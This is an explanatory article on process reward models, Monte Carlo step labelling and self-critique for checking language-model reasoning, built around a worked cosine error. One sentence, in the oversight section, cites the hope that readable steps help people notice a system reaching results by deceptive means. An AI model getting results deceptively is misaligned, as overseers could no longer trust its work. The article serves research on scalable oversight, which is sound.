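# Checking a Model's Reasoning Step by Step: Process Reward Models and Self-Critique

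## What does it mean to check reasoning step by step?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often work through a problem in writing before they answer it. Checking the reasoning step by step means judging each piece of that written work, not only the final answer. The two main ways to do this are training a separate model to score every step and asking the model that wrote the steps to look for its own mistakes. Most of the research is on mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a line is right.

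### Traces and steps

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has just written. The intermediate steps it writes before the final answer are its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that traces "really are just text": training teaches the model to fill a scratchpad first, and special markers separate the scratchpad from the reply. In gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the trace goes into a channel named "analysis" and the reply into one named "final", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

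Writing out intermediate steps helps a model solve hard problems. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through the network has a fixed depth, however hard the question is. A model that writes down a partial result can read it back and continue from there, so it can take more steps on a harder problem. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACES* that hard questions often take several thousand tokens, and that much of that is double-checking. They made open models give their current best answer after every step, and found that when a model ended up right, it could already give the right answer about a third of the way through, on average.

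Outsiders cannot always read a model's full reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive from Claude is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and OpenAI does not offer the raw text from its hosted models either. This is one reason published work on step checking relies on open models.

A *step* is a unit of the trace that a checker judges individually, given what came before it. Step boundaries are a matter of convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on a new line. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats each sentence as a step. Splitting the text at blank lines is also very common.

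None of these rules follows the logic very well. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, collected thousands of model-written solutions and found that some models used so many blank lines that the pieces made no sense alone, while others put several inferences into one long paragraph. The team removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones between logical steps. *StepWiser* (2025) uses a more explicit rule, that each chunk should serve one objective and a new chunk should start when the purpose of the reasoning shifts. But Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, conclude that the field has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends. Computer code is especially hard to divide because its logic is nested, and a cut in the wrong place can make correct but unfinished work look like an error.

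### A wrong step and what follows from it

One problem in ProcessBench is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, solved it in five steps, numbered 0 to 4 in the benchmark.

| Step | What the model wrote, in brief | Does it follow from what came before? | Any error so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any whole number k | Yes | No |
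| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes | No |
| 2 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No | Yes |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | So n = 28 | Yes | Yes |

The formula in step 2 lacks a minus sign. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, so the model ends up with an angle whose cosine has the wrong sign: cos 568° is about −0.883, but cos 28° is about +0.883. The model was right that the cosine curve is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into 152° in a single line. The correct answer is 152.

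The model makes no further mistakes after step 2. Step 3 is a true statement about cosines, and step 4 draws the only conclusion that steps 0 to 3 allow. One careful marker would fail step 4 because its conclusion is false, and another would pass it because the inference is valid, even though both understand the trigonometry. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem with a solver who miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3 and then does correct algebra with the wrong value.

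They instead ask the checker to find only the *first error*, or to report that there is none. For the cosine solution the right response is "2". *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by labelling the solution up to each step, rather than each step in isolation. Let y be 1 if the solution so far contains an error and 0 if it does not. The cosine solution then has the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the first error is the step where the label changes from 0 to 1. Once y is 1 it stays 1, because adding steps does not remove an earlier error, and the label of the whole solution is the largest label in the row.

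The first-error convention suits short solutions that run straight from problem to answer. It works less well for newer models, whose long traces often go wrong and then recover. Suppose the model had gone on to test n = 28, noticed the wrong sign, returned to 208° and reached 152. The convention would still count everything from step 2 onward as wrong, including the repair. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for such traces. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong ("error propagation"), and a step that corrects the mistake or starts afresh without error is right ("error cessation").

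They also tested three existing step-scoring models on solutions with correct final answers. The best model accepted 98% of the solutions without mistakes and 88% of those with a mistake that was later corrected. The weakest accepted 79% and 27%, respectively. The two sets of solutions may differ in other ways, such as length, so the convention may not explain the whole gap. But the scorers trained on older solutions without backtracking did have trouble with corrected mistakes.

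### Judging the outcome and judging the process

*Outcome supervision* trains or grades a model on its final result, while *process supervision* does so on the individual steps. For the cosine problem, outcome supervision shows only that the answer, 28, is wrong. Process supervision shows that steps 0 and 1 are sound and that the solution fails at step 2.

Grading the answer and grading the steps can also give opposite results. If the problem is changed to cos 630° and the model makes the same moves, it subtracts 360° to get 270°, applies its false identity to get −90°, drops the sign because cosine is even, and answers 90. That answer is correct, since the cosines of 270° and 90° are both zero. A grader who looks only at the answer gives full marks, but one who reads the steps should still stop at the line that uses the false identity.

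Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common enough to matter. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, they made up about half of the solutions with right answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision, counted these cases separately because checking against an answer key catches only wrong final answers.

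Nwadike and colleagues raise a different objection to grading by answers. A model's training data may have included the question, or thousands like it, so a right answer may come from recall or from familiar patterns. An accuracy figure does not show how the model reached the answer.

### Logical coherence

Step checkers mostly test for *logical coherence*, which has three requirements. A step must follow from the problem, the earlier steps, and accepted background knowledge such as the rules of trigonometry. It must also be consistent with everything before it and relevant to the question.

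Step 2 of the cosine solution meets two of these demands. It bears on the question, because the model needs some way to get from 208° to an angle below 180°, and it contradicts nothing the model had already written. It fails the other demand because it doesn't follow from what came before. A checker that looked only for contradictions would miss this error, and some of the methods that Lee and Hockenmaier survey in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) check only whether a step conflicts with earlier ones. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) uses a model that checks for mathematical errors and consistency errors separately before it scores the step.

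The requirement that a step be relevant to the question is the loosest of the three. Lightman and colleagues told their human labellers to mark a step positive only if it was correct and moved the solution forward, and to mark a correct step that made no progress neutral. In the first phase of the project, labellers could guide a solution from one acceptable step to the next, and they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but rarely useful. But requiring every step to make progress is too strict, because a solver who tries a promising method and finds that it fails has still written something relevant. Relevance is therefore a weaker condition than what Lee and Hockenmaier call utility, which is whether a step contributes to reaching the right answer.

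These words have other meanings in the research papers. Lee and Hockenmaier use "coherence" only for whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs. For example, a step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing has explained where the 42 came from. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, use "trace coherence" for the absence of certain kinds of error and "validity" for the soundness of the whole argument. They warn that locally coherent steps do not guarantee a correct answer. Steps 3 and 4 above support this warning. Their own experiment supports it less clearly, because they assessed coherence only in traces whose final answer was right.

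A coherent trace can still be false. Suppose a question says that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, which puts his death in 1955. If the question misprints the birth year as 1889, a model that answers 1965 has reasoned correctly but reached a false answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) therefore has graders rate factuality and coherence on separate five-point scales. The two are harder to separate in mathematics, since the bad identity in step 2 is both a false statement and a faulty inference.

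The misprinted birth year also shows that a coherent trace can end in a wrong answer, and the cos 630° solution shows that an incoherent one can end in a right answer. A coherent trace can be harmful, since a plan for a fraud can meet all three demands, with each step following from the last and bearing on the question. Coherence does not establish *faithfulness* either, which is the degree to which the written trace reflects what produced the answer.

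### Who does the checking

The first kind of checker is an external scorer. A *process reward model* reads the problem and the solution and gives each step a score, which users often interpret as the probability that the step is correct. An *outcome reward model*, by contrast, learns from final answers and scores the solution as a whole.

The second kind of checker is the model itself. In *self-critique*, a model rereads its own steps and identifies any that are wrong. This avoids training a second system, but a model that relied on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) while solving the problem may rely on it again while checking.

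Developers can also have a different general-purpose model check the steps, and researchers call a model in this role a *critic model*. Zheng and colleagues print the critique that one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote of the cosine solution. It found no error in steps 0 and 1, questioned the identity in step 2, and tested it on an angle of 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2 and the cosine of 150° is −√3/2, so the identity fails, and the critic returned 2 as the index of the faulty step. A process reward model that worked well would have given the same step a low score without explaining why.

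Knowing where the error is can be useful even when a verdict of "wrong" is enough to reject the solution, partly because it helps with training. A model trained only on verdicts about whole solutions has to infer which step was wrong. Lightman and colleagues think that removing the need for this inference explains much of the advantage they found for process supervision. They also observe that without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake anyway.

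The other part concerns oversight. Zheng and colleagues present error-finding as a tool for supervising AI systems whose work approaches or exceeds what people can do, a problem known as *scalable oversight*. Someone who could not have solved a problem, and would struggle to grade a long solution to it, may still be able to judge a single line that a checker has flagged. For example, a person with a pocket calculator can test the identity in step 2 in a few seconds. Uesato and colleagues also hoped that, in the longer term, steps people can follow would help them notice when a system gets attractive results by deceptive or unethical means.

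## How does a process reward model score each step?

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model retrained to output a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a PRM scored the five steps of the cosine solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.40. The low third score is for step 2, the false identity.

### From text to a number

After software splits the solution into steps, the PRM needs a fixed position in the text for each step's score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, insert a special marker after each step and read the score there. Lightman and colleagues read it at the step's last token.

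Most language models process text from left to right, so the score for step 2 depends only on the problem and steps 0 to 2. One pass over the whole solution therefore gives all five scores. A PRM can also score an unfinished solution, which is useful for steering a model while it writes. But it can't use an absurd conclusion as evidence against an earlier step. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes BiPRM, a design that adds a second reading from right to left for this purpose.

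There are two common ways to get the number. One is to have the model predict a verdict as if it were the next word. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and counted neutral as positive when scoring. Li and colleagues use only "Yes" and "No". If *a* and *b* are the model's raw outputs for those two words, the score is

r = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The other way is to swap the part of the network that predicts words for a small classification head. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen models, using a two-layer head. In the standard formula, the head produces a single number *u*, and the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

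The two designs are mathematically very close. Dividing the top and bottom of the Yes/No formula by eᵃ gives σ(a − b), so the token version also applies a sigmoid to one number. Its practical advantage is that Lightman and colleagues could train it with ordinary language-model software. They needed low learning rates to keep training stable, because classifying steps is so different from predicting text.

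### The training loss

Let yₜ be 1 if step *t* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let rₜ be the PRM's score. (This reverses the coding used above for the first error, where 1 meant that an error had occurred.) Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual loss, called cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ].

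Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given step. A correct step scored 0.98 adds −log 0.98, or about 0.02. The false identity, scored 0.15, adds −log 0.85, or about 0.16. It would have added about 3.5 if the PRM had scored it 0.97, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. Over many similar steps, the loss is lowest when the score equals the fraction of them that are correct, which is why people read the score as a probability.

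Some PRMs learn from comparisons instead. Given two steps, *u* and *v*, the PRM learns to make σ(f(u) − f(v)) large when *u* is better, where *f* is its raw score. Adding the same constant to both raw scores doesn't change the loss, so the PRM learns to rank steps without any particular score having a fixed meaning.

Correct steps also outnumber wrong ones, even in bad solutions. In PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected, only 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, but 73% of the labelled steps are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) names this imbalance as one reason PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

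### Why training stops at the first error

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on labels only up to the first wrong step, mainly to make a cleaner comparison with outcome supervision. With these labels, the only extra information process supervision provides is the location of that mistake. Labels on later steps would have given it a further advantage. Stopping early also kept the human labelling effort similar for the two methods.

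Zhang and colleagues also removed everything after the first wrong step. They reasoned that it no longer matters whether later steps are valid, and that labels for those steps might interfere with the model's training.

A PRM trained this way gets no labels for steps that follow an error, so the scores of 0.60 and 0.40 in the cosine example are extrapolations, and there is little reason to trust them. Some methods of scoring a whole solution still use these scores.

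### From step scores to a solution score

To choose between solutions, a user needs to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Other common choices are the minimum, the last score and the average, all of which *VersaPRM* (2025) uses. Another option is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores.

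The table applies these rules to the cosine example and to two more invented solutions.

| Step scores (illustrative) | Product | Minimum | Last | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.97, 0.15, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Twenty steps at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Five steps at 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The average largely hides the bad step in the first solution. The product penalises length, so it ranks the five-step solution above the twenty-step one, although every step of the longer solution has a higher score. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate, because twenty steps with a 2% risk each have a one-in-three chance of containing an error. But if a PRM gives 0.98 even to a trivial restatement of the question, the product lowers a solution's score for being thorough.

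Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias of this kind, but it hardly affected accuracy. When their PRM chose from 1,860 solutions to each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum.

In *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026), a Qwen PRM chose among 32 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 216 of the problems but got almost the same number of answers right, 372 and 369, so it is hard to tell from answer accuracy which reasoning a rule selects.

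Zheng also deleted a step from one solution in each pool and scored the shortened solution. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product, so it can raise the solution's score. Across seven PRMs and two benchmarks, the deletion changed which solution was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. In 96% of cases, the deletion could not have removed either rule's original choice, and every change in those cases was a switch to the shortened solution. For the Qwen PRM, the difference between the rules was one or two percentage points and could have been due to chance.

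### From a score to a located error

To find the first error, a user sets a threshold and takes the earliest step whose score falls below it. For the cosine scores, a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies step 2. A threshold of 0.1 finds no error, and one of 0.975 flags step 1, where the arithmetic is fine.

A threshold other than 0.5 sometimes works better. Lightman and colleagues found that their large PRM was slightly biased towards positive verdicts, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative.

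On ProcessBench, researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score. F1 combines the share of flawed solutions in which the checker locates the error (*a*) with the share of sound solutions that it passes (*b*). The formula is 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either share is low. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues tested on very hard problems passed 95% of the sound solutions but located only 4% of the errors. Its F1 was 7.7%, whereas a simple average would have been almost 50%.

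Some PRMs produce scores with no natural cut-off, so Jia and colleagues tuned a threshold for them on competition problems. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tuned the threshold on grade-school problems, and also tried using the change in score from one step to the next. Both tuned on part of the benchmark. Someone with a new kind of problem may have no labelled solutions to tune on, and a threshold that suits school arithmetic may not suit olympiad proofs.

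### Two meanings of a score

A step's score can estimate either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name "process reward model" (PRM) for models that estimate the first and call those that estimate the second *value models*. Many published PRMs are value models by this definition. What a model estimates depends on its training labels. Human labels usually record whether a step is correct, while Monte Carlo labels record how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step.

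Whether a step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to the right answer can differ widely. On a very hard problem, the solver will probably fail even after a correct first step. The false identity in the cos 630° example still leads to the right answer. Unlike correctness, likely success also depends on which model continues the solution, since a strong model may finish from a point where a weak one would fail.

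The best way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. Suppose a flawless solution to a hard problem has estimated chances of success of 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.99 after its four steps. The product is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.30, so both penalise the solution because the problem looked hard at the start. The last score, 0.99, already reflects all four steps. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on judgements of correctness. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had earlier found that the last score did poorly with human labels and much better with automatic ones.

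Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If a user rates a solution by its lowest step score, the rating often reflects the answer more than the reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe two models, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that predict both correctness and future success, using a separate head for each.

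### Conditional reward modelling

The usual loss adds up a separate term for each step, and nothing in it requires the combined scores to predict whether the final answer is right. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, build this requirement into training. Their PRM predicts h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step *t* given that it has not gone wrong before. The probability that it is still sound after step *t* is then

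S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

For the last step, *T*, the method treats S(T) as the probability that the final answer is right.

If the cosine scores were values of 1 − h, S would fall from 0.98 to 0.95, then to 0.14, 0.09 and 0.03. Each drop is the probability that the first error is at that step. The method can therefore locate the first error without a threshold by picking the most likely step, which here would be step 2, at 81%.

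S(T) is the same product that Lightman and colleagues used. The difference is that this method trains the product directly, with three loss terms:

- If the final answer is right, the loss is −log S(T), which pushes the probability of a sound solution up.
- If the answer is wrong, one term is −log(1 − S(T)), which pushes that probability down.
- A further term for wrong answers is the negative log of the probability that the first error is at the labelled step.

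When the team trained the PRM without the third term and used it to choose among 128 solutions per problem, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Including the term for only half of the data gave 55.0%.

The paper also argues that S means the same thing for every problem, so users can compare scores across problems. It tests this by pooling solutions to different questions and measuring how well each PRM ranks the right ones above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper's model did slightly better than an ordinary PRM, scoring 0.850 against 0.845 on one dataset and 0.801 against 0.781 on another.

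The method wrongly assumes that reasoning is sound exactly when the answer is right. The cos 630° solution has a right answer, so the first loss term would train the PRM to accept the false identity. S(t) also can't rise, so it can't reflect a solver fixing an earlier mistake. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) similarly criticizes existing PRMs for not combining step and outcome labels with flexible movement between states of the reasoning.

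### How far to trust a score

A PRM is *calibrated* if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether PRM scores match the chance of reaching the right answer by having models complete partial solutions many times and comparing the success rate with the score. The scores were usually too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. The average gap between score and success rate was about 0.51 for one small reasoning model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition.

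Part of this gap arises because a score can measure either whether a step is correct or how likely the solution is to succeed. The main PRM in the study was trained on labels that marked steps as right or wrong, so a correct opening step on an AIME problem deserves a high score even if the solver has little chance of finishing. Still, the result shows that such scores are a poor guide to success. According to the study, a PRM also has no information about which model will continue the solution.

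To fix this, they retrained the output layer to predict a range, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the chance of success. That cut the gap in the AIME example to about 0.07.

A better estimate helps decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log 0.01 / log(1 − *p*), rounded up. This is 7 attempts when *p* is 0.5 and 44 when it is 0.1. With the original scores, sampling by this rule almost always stopped after one attempt. The weakest model's accuracy on competition problems was 23%, compared with 48% for a fixed 64 attempts. With the corrected scores, it reached 46% using about two thirds as many attempts as the fixed 64.

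When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, recalibration can change how solutions rank even if it keeps the step scores in the same order. For example, if recalibration raised 0.98 to 0.99 and 0.93 to 0.94, the twenty-step solution in the table would now beat the five-step one, by 0.82 to 0.73. Park and colleagues say that calibration is unnecessary if the goal is only to rank solutions, which is true when the solution's score is the minimum or the last step score.

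A calibrated score can also be useless. If 89% of steps are correct, a PRM that gives every step 0.89 is perfectly calibrated but finds no errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes this point and recommends metrics that measure both calibration and how well scores separate correct steps from incorrect ones. It also reports that 100 labelled examples were enough to cut a step-judging model's calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011.

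Li and colleagues add a second output to the PRM that estimates how reliable each score is. Their training data record how many of 16 continuations from each step reached the right answer. An ordinary PRM would treat 12 successes out of 16 as a target of exactly 0.75, although another 16 attempts might give 10 or 14. Their model predicts a distribution over the chance of success, with a mean μ and a concentration κ. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so a score of 0.8 has an uncertainty of about 0.18 when κ is 4 and 0.04 when κ is 99.

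The team used this to stop sampling once the best solution was reliably ahead, and otherwise to restart from a doubtful step. This used up to a third fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, and was slightly more accurate. The PRM found wrong steps about as well as before, so the gain came from knowing when to rely on its scores.

A model's uncertainty can also help a person decide which verdicts to check first. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had a model write ten separate judgements of each step and measured its uncertainty by how much the verdicts varied. On 1,152 steps with human labels, a wrong verdict had higher uncertainty than a right one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, many confident verdicts were still wrong.

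## Where do step labels come from, and what do they measure?

A PRM learns from labeled steps, and developers get the labels in four ways. They pay people to judge each step, have a model finish each partial solution many times and count how many attempts reach the right answer, ask a strong model to judge each step, or check each step with a rule-based program. These methods differ in cost, typical mistakes and what they measure.

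### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K in 2023, and papers from 2026 still use it as the standard set of human labels. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. One model, built on GPT-4, wrote all the solutions. The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, but the team left out quality-control items and tasks that a labeller could not complete.

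Labellers knew the correct final answer, which could alert them to their own misunderstandings. They did not get a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. In the main phase of the project, they read each solution from the beginning and stopped at the first step they marked negative.

The paper describes the neutral label in two ways. The labelling instructions use it for correct steps that make no progress, while the main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. The instructions also require positive and neutral steps to be easy to verify, and every other step is negative. Read literally, this makes a true statement negative if it rests on a calculation that the reader can't easily verify. The labels therefore record whether a careful reader would accept a step, which is not quite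 the same as whether the step is correct.

Most developers merge the neutral label with the positive one. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, kept it as a middle value and trained the PRM to predict a number instead of a class. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 56.5 to 60.6. The new PRM located more errors but also rejected many more sound solutions. On one set of olympiad problems, it passed 56% of the sound solutions, compared with 87% for the ordinary PRM.

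Human labellers also make mistakes. To join the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. During that phase, the team kept slipping test questions into the work and removed labellers whose quality dropped. Pisano and Navigli's inference that up to a quarter of the final labels may be wrong therefore doesn't follow from the 75% minimum.

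A PRM learns little from labels on obvious errors, so the team mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, unless the automatic grader had marked a correct answer wrong, which happened occasionally. The main phase had ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM between rounds so that they could select new solutions that it misjudged.

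Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Human labels were too expensive to test this directly, so they ran a simulation with their large PRM as the labeller. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong-answer ones it scored highest, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They compared how fast accuracy grew as these sets got larger with how fast it grew for randomly chosen sets.

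The simulation left out the retraining between rounds. When the team added it, training became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the resulting PRMs were no better. The 2.6 figure therefore supports choosing convincing wrong answers, but it doesn't measure the full procedure behind PRM800K.

### Monte Carlo labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) did without human labellers. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a language model called the *completer* continues the solution from that step several times, usually eight. If *m* of *k* continuations reach the known answer, the estimate is

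c = m / k.

The *soft label* is c itself. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

A capable completer may correct a wrong step and still reach the right answer, but the hard label is based on the assumption that this can't happen. The table uses invented counts to show how it could happen in the cosine solution, assuming the completer solves the problem from scratch in 7 of 8 attempts.

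| Step | Any error so far? | Completions that reach 152 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cosine repeats every 360° | No | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1: cos 568° = cos 208° | No | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2: the false identity | Yes | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 3: cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Yes | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4: n = 28 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

After step 2, three of the eight completions test the identity, find that its sign is wrong and go back to 208°, which is enough for the hard label to mark the false identity as correct. Step 4 is the first step labeled 0, so a PRM trained on this solution learns to accept the mistake and reject the conclusion that follows from it.

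In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) give a real example in which the completer repairs an obvious error in step 6 and still gets the right answer. They also ran completions from 1,000 steps of PRM800K, and some steps that people had marked wrong still led to a right answer at least once.

A false step can pass without any repair as well. In the cos 630° version of the problem, all eight completions might succeed.

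Monte Carlo labels can also mark correct steps as wrong. If each completion succeeds with probability *p*, the hard label from eight completions is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. On a difficult problem, the completer might succeed only 10% of the time even after a correct step. The method would then mark that step wrong 43% of the time. Using more completions would reduce these errors but pass more incorrect steps. With 32 completions, a correct step with a 10% success rate passes 97% of the time, but so does an incorrect step that the completer repairs 10% of the time.

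The method is also expensive in computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 completions, each of which may run to the end of the problem. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, cut this cost with a method called OmegaPRM. Since a PRM needs labels only up to the first error, OmegaPRM looks for that error by binary search:

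1. Take a solution with a wrong answer and run eight completions from its midpoint.
2. If any of them succeeds, treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If none succeeds, search the first half.
3. Repeat until the remaining piece is a single step.

For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes four rounds of completions instead of 16. But the search relies on the same assumption as the hard label. In the cosine example, it would start at step 2, where three completions succeed, and move on to the later steps. It would then check step 3, where one completion succeeds, and report step 4 as the first error, as the slower method does.

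OmegaPRM also saves its completions in a tree, so that one which ends in a wrong answer can be the subject of the next search. It gives each completion a priority,

Q = α^(1 − c) × β^(length / L),

where c is the success rate at the point where the completion started, and α, β and L are constants. With the team's values (0.5, 0.9 and 500 tokens), a 500-token failure has a priority of 0.76 if it started where 75% of completions succeed, and 0.54 if it started where 25% do. A second term favours parts of the tree that the search has rarely visited. The aim is to find mistakes that the model should have avoided, an idea that Luo and colleagues took from the convincing wrong answers in PRM800K.

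With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method 200,000, a 75-fold difference in quantity that doesn't measure accuracy. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels. They acknowledge that the labels contain noise and that its effect is uncertain. They also point out that the method needs problems with known answers, which rules out open-ended tasks.

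### Correcting Monte Carlo labels

Comparing a step's success rate with the success rate from scratch can reduce the noise. Sun and colleagues divide the first by the second and mark the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. (Their full formula also accounts for the probability the completer assigned to each continuation.) In the cosine example, step 1 has a ratio of 1 and the false identity has 0.375 / 0.875, or 0.43, so this rule correctly marks the identity as the first error. If one more completion had recovered, though, the ratio would have been 0.57 and the identity would have passed.

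They also adjust the binary search to the problem's difficulty. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the first error tended to come earlier on harder problems, so the search starts at an earlier step on those problems. It also draws more completions when successes are rare. Together, these changes reduce the work of labelling by 64% compared with checking every step in order.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the noise in Monte Carlo labels by having four open models label the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench and comparing the results with the human labels. When the completer rarely solved the problem from scratch, it often placed the first error too early, because it failed even when continuing from correct steps. When the stronger Qwen completers placed the error too late, it was mostly on problems they usually solved, where they could correct the mistake and still reach the right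 answer. But labels on those problems were more accurate overall, and the wrong ones were usually only a step or so off.

SCAN uses these patterns in two ways. First, it keeps only problems that the completer usually solves. Solutions with right answers become positive examples without any further checking, and only those with wrong answers go through the expensive step-by-step completions. Second, it softens the labels just before the apparent error. For the two steps before it, the label is

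min(c / s, 1),

where s is the success rate from scratch. All earlier steps get the hard label. In the cosine example, the apparent error is at step 4, so the labels become 1, 1, 0.43, 0.14 and 0. The false identity no longer counts as correct.

Ding and colleagues used a small completer with 1.5 billion parameters and report needing 6% of the computation of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. The smaller of their two datasets took about 174 GPU hours. A PRM trained on the larger one, with 197,000 examples, reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a similar PRM trained on PRM800K.

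The SCAN model did worse on hard problems than its average suggests. It was well ahead on grade-school problems (80.9 against 68.2) but behind on one of the two olympiad sets (45.9 against 50.7), where it accepted only 48% of the sound solutions. This may be because it was trained only on problems that the completer could usually solve.

This kind of correction also can't fix some errors. If no completion from a sound step succeeds, the step keeps a label of 0 whatever the value of s. The cos 630° solution would become a positive example because its answer is right, without anyone checking its steps.

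### Labels from a judging model

A developer can instead show the solution to a strong language model and ask whether each step is correct. The resulting labels are meant to measure the same thing as human labels, but they cost much less. In principle, this method doesn't require a known answer. The judge may miss errors, or make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the solution.

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models, compared Monte Carlo labels, labels from a model judge, and human labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset and tested it on the four parts of ProcessBench. The Monte Carlo labels came from two datasets, the public one from *Math-Shepherd* and one the team built from its own models' solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the steps of those same solutions to produce the second kind of label. The human labels came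 from PRM800K, minus the examples that overlapped with the test.

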